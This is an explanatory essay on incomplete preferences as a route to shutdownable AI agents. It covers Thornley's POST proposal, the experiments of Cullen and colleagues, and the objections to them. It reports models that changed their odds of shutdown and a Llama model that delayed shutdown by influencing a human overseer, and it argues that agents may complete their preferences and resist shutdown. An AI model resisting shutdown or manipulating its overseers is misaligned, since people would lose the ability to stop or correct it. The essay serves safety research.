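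A little outside evidence can be enough to settle whether the shopper prefers to taste the fruit. Suppose a friend likes it, which is twice as likely if the shopper would value it at 80 as if she would value it at 50. Updating every probability in her original range of 0.2 to 0.7 gives a new range of 0.33 to 0.82. She now expects between 60 and 75 points from the fruit, so she still can't rank it against bread for today's meal. But every probability in the new range is above 0.27, so she prefers to taste the fruit even with a discount factor of 0.7.

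The worst-case rule leads to the same decisions here. A shopper who follows it refuses the fruit at a discount factor of 0.7 and tastes it at 0.9. Her ranking is complete in both cases, so completing a ranking does not ensure that she will learn about an outcome she hasn't tried.

The trap depends on inertia. Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it, and that choosing a plan incomparable with the status quo would be equally rational. If the shopper tossed a coin whenever she had no preference, she would have a 97% chance of tasting the fruit within five opportunities, and tasting it would fill the gap in her preferences.

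### Agents trained to have a gap

Thornley wants to create a gap in the agent's preferences deliberately, and to have the agent choose at random between the options it has no preference between, to make sure that people can shut down advanced AI agents. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, these agents should allow shutdown even if they have learned the wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

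A trajectory is a possible sequence of situations and actions that ends when somebody shuts the agent down. Thornley cites two theorems that assume complete preferences and imply that, under plausible conditions, an agent will rarely lack a preference about when this happens. If an agent with complete preferences finds a short trajectory and a long one equally good, adding one paperclip to the long one makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

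Thornley proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. Such an agent prefers a long trajectory with five paperclips to an equally long one with four. It has no preference between a long trajectory with five paperclips and a short trajectory with one, and it would still have none if the long trajectory contained a million.

Ordinary gaps in preference are smaller than a POST agent's. The shopper's gap disappears once bread is worth more than 71 points, and someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint will choose pistachio if the mint has raisins in it. Thornley calls such preferences locally incomplete and those of a POST agent globally incomplete. Sampling can't close the POST agent's gap, because the agent may already know exactly how many paperclips each life contains.

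Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. By this definition, the viewer who watched thrillers on 62% of evenings and documentaries on the rest had no preference, although she enjoyed thrillers more. Random choice can therefore come from noise as well as from an incomplete preference.

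In the real world, an agent can seldom choose how long it will live, but it may be able to change the odds. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies Neutrality, which roughly means that the agent never accepts a worse result to make one lifespan more likely than another.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model drafting a speech. The model has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, in which case its draft will score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, in which case it will score 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Changing the odds raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximises expected score will do it. A neutral model won't, because its draft would be one point worse whenever shutdown came.

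### Training and testing such agents

To train an agent to choose at random between lengths, Cullen and colleagues give it the same task many times in a row and prevent it from remembering its earlier attempts. In one version, the agent moves around a small grid and collects coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. On attempt number i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

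Here λ is a constant below 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen a life of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long life on its first four attempts. On the fifth, collecting everything available earns 0.81 in a long life and 1.23 in a short one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time. Dividing by m removes any advantage a long life has from containing more coins.

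The earliest test, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, used simple agents in grids like these and found that the method worked. Cullen and colleagues then used the method to train neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, where the agent always chooses the same length, to 1, where it chooses two lengths equally often. Agents trained with the method scored 0.75 to 0.77, a split of roughly 79 to 21, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The method's agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, compared with 64–67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from relying too heavily on the training grids.

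Two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were also trained on multiple-choice questions about when to finish a task. Before training, Qwen chose the later finish 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. After training, both chose it about half the time, and they almost always chose the best result available for the finish time they picked. The questions stated the score for each option, so ignorance of the scores can't explain why the models chose randomly between finish times.

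Questions like the one about the speech tested whether the models had also become neutral. The table gives the results of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

| Model | Average probability of changing the odds of shutdown | Share of questions on which this was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 42% | 53% |
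| Llama, after training | 23% | 0% |

This is a substantial change, especially since the training questions did not involve any odds. But Neutrality requires an agent to refuse every time, so a model that changes the odds 30% of the time falls short. It would come close if developers always took its most likely answer. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would improve its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, where a smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

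Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much. In a grid where a short life can yield a coin worth 2 and a long life a coin worth 4, a perfectly neutral agent averages 3 points, and an agent that always delays shutdown gets 4. If the long-life coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. Both agents would still count as fully useful, because Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length of life chosen. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay your taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid. That argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely.

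Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test. Thornley anticipates the objection, arguing that deployed agents will seldom choose at random because almost every real action leaves some chance of each length. This answers the worry about random choices but not the whole objection, because in the speech example the neutral choice isn't random and still lowers the expected score by half a point. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments that they would resist catastrophically need further assumptions and evidence.

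### Whether an agent would fill the gap

A trained gap in an agent's preferences is useful only if it lasts. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that it may not, because an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards by completing them. The argument starts with two friends, John and David, who have to share a pizza and enjoy the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
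| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Sometimes somebody offers John and David a different pizza, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others, which is the same pattern as with the ice cream. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni.

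They can both gain from a contract. John agrees to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose, over many evenings, ten that would have ended with mushroom now end with anchovy, and ten that would have ended with anchovy now end with pepperoni. John loses 10 points on the first set of evenings and gains 20 on the second. David gains 20 on the first and loses 10 on the second. Each is 10 points better off, as if ten mushroom pizzas had become pepperoni.

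A single agent with a gap in its preferences resembles this pair, so it has a reason to commit to a more complete ranking. Suppose mushroom stands for a long life with few paperclips, pepperoni for a long life with many, and anchovy for a short life. An agent that completed its ranking this way would prefer the long life with many paperclips to the short life, and might resist shutdown to get it.

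The essay presents this as a sketch and lists several weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they consider a swap but plan ahead when they sign the contract. They also have to expect the same offers. If they don't, they may not find a contract that suits both, although they could bet with each other or buy insurance instead. The argument therefore doesn't directly apply to Bewley's shopper, whose gap consists entirely of differing probabilities. She can also close the gap more simply by eating the fruit.

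Thornley responds to a related argument, that other people could exploit an agent with a gap in its preferences. Someone with no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than she started with. An agent that foresaw such losses might complete its preferences to prevent them. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan, such as never to accept plain mint after giving up mint with chips, and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes a choice depend on the past. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs sticking to a plan to be possible, and that people clearly can do it.

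This protects the agent from exploitation, but nobody exploits John and David, who only miss an improvement. A plan could secure that improvement too, if the agent always accepted trades of mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. But it would then reliably choose between lives of different lengths, which the training was supposed to prevent.

The contract leaves the overall frequency of anchovy unchanged, so an agent that followed it would, on average, face early shutdown as often as before. But that is not much help to someone trying to shut it down when the contract requires it to prefer the longer life. The published tests can't resolve this, because the agents in them had no opportunity to commit in advance to a way of choosing.
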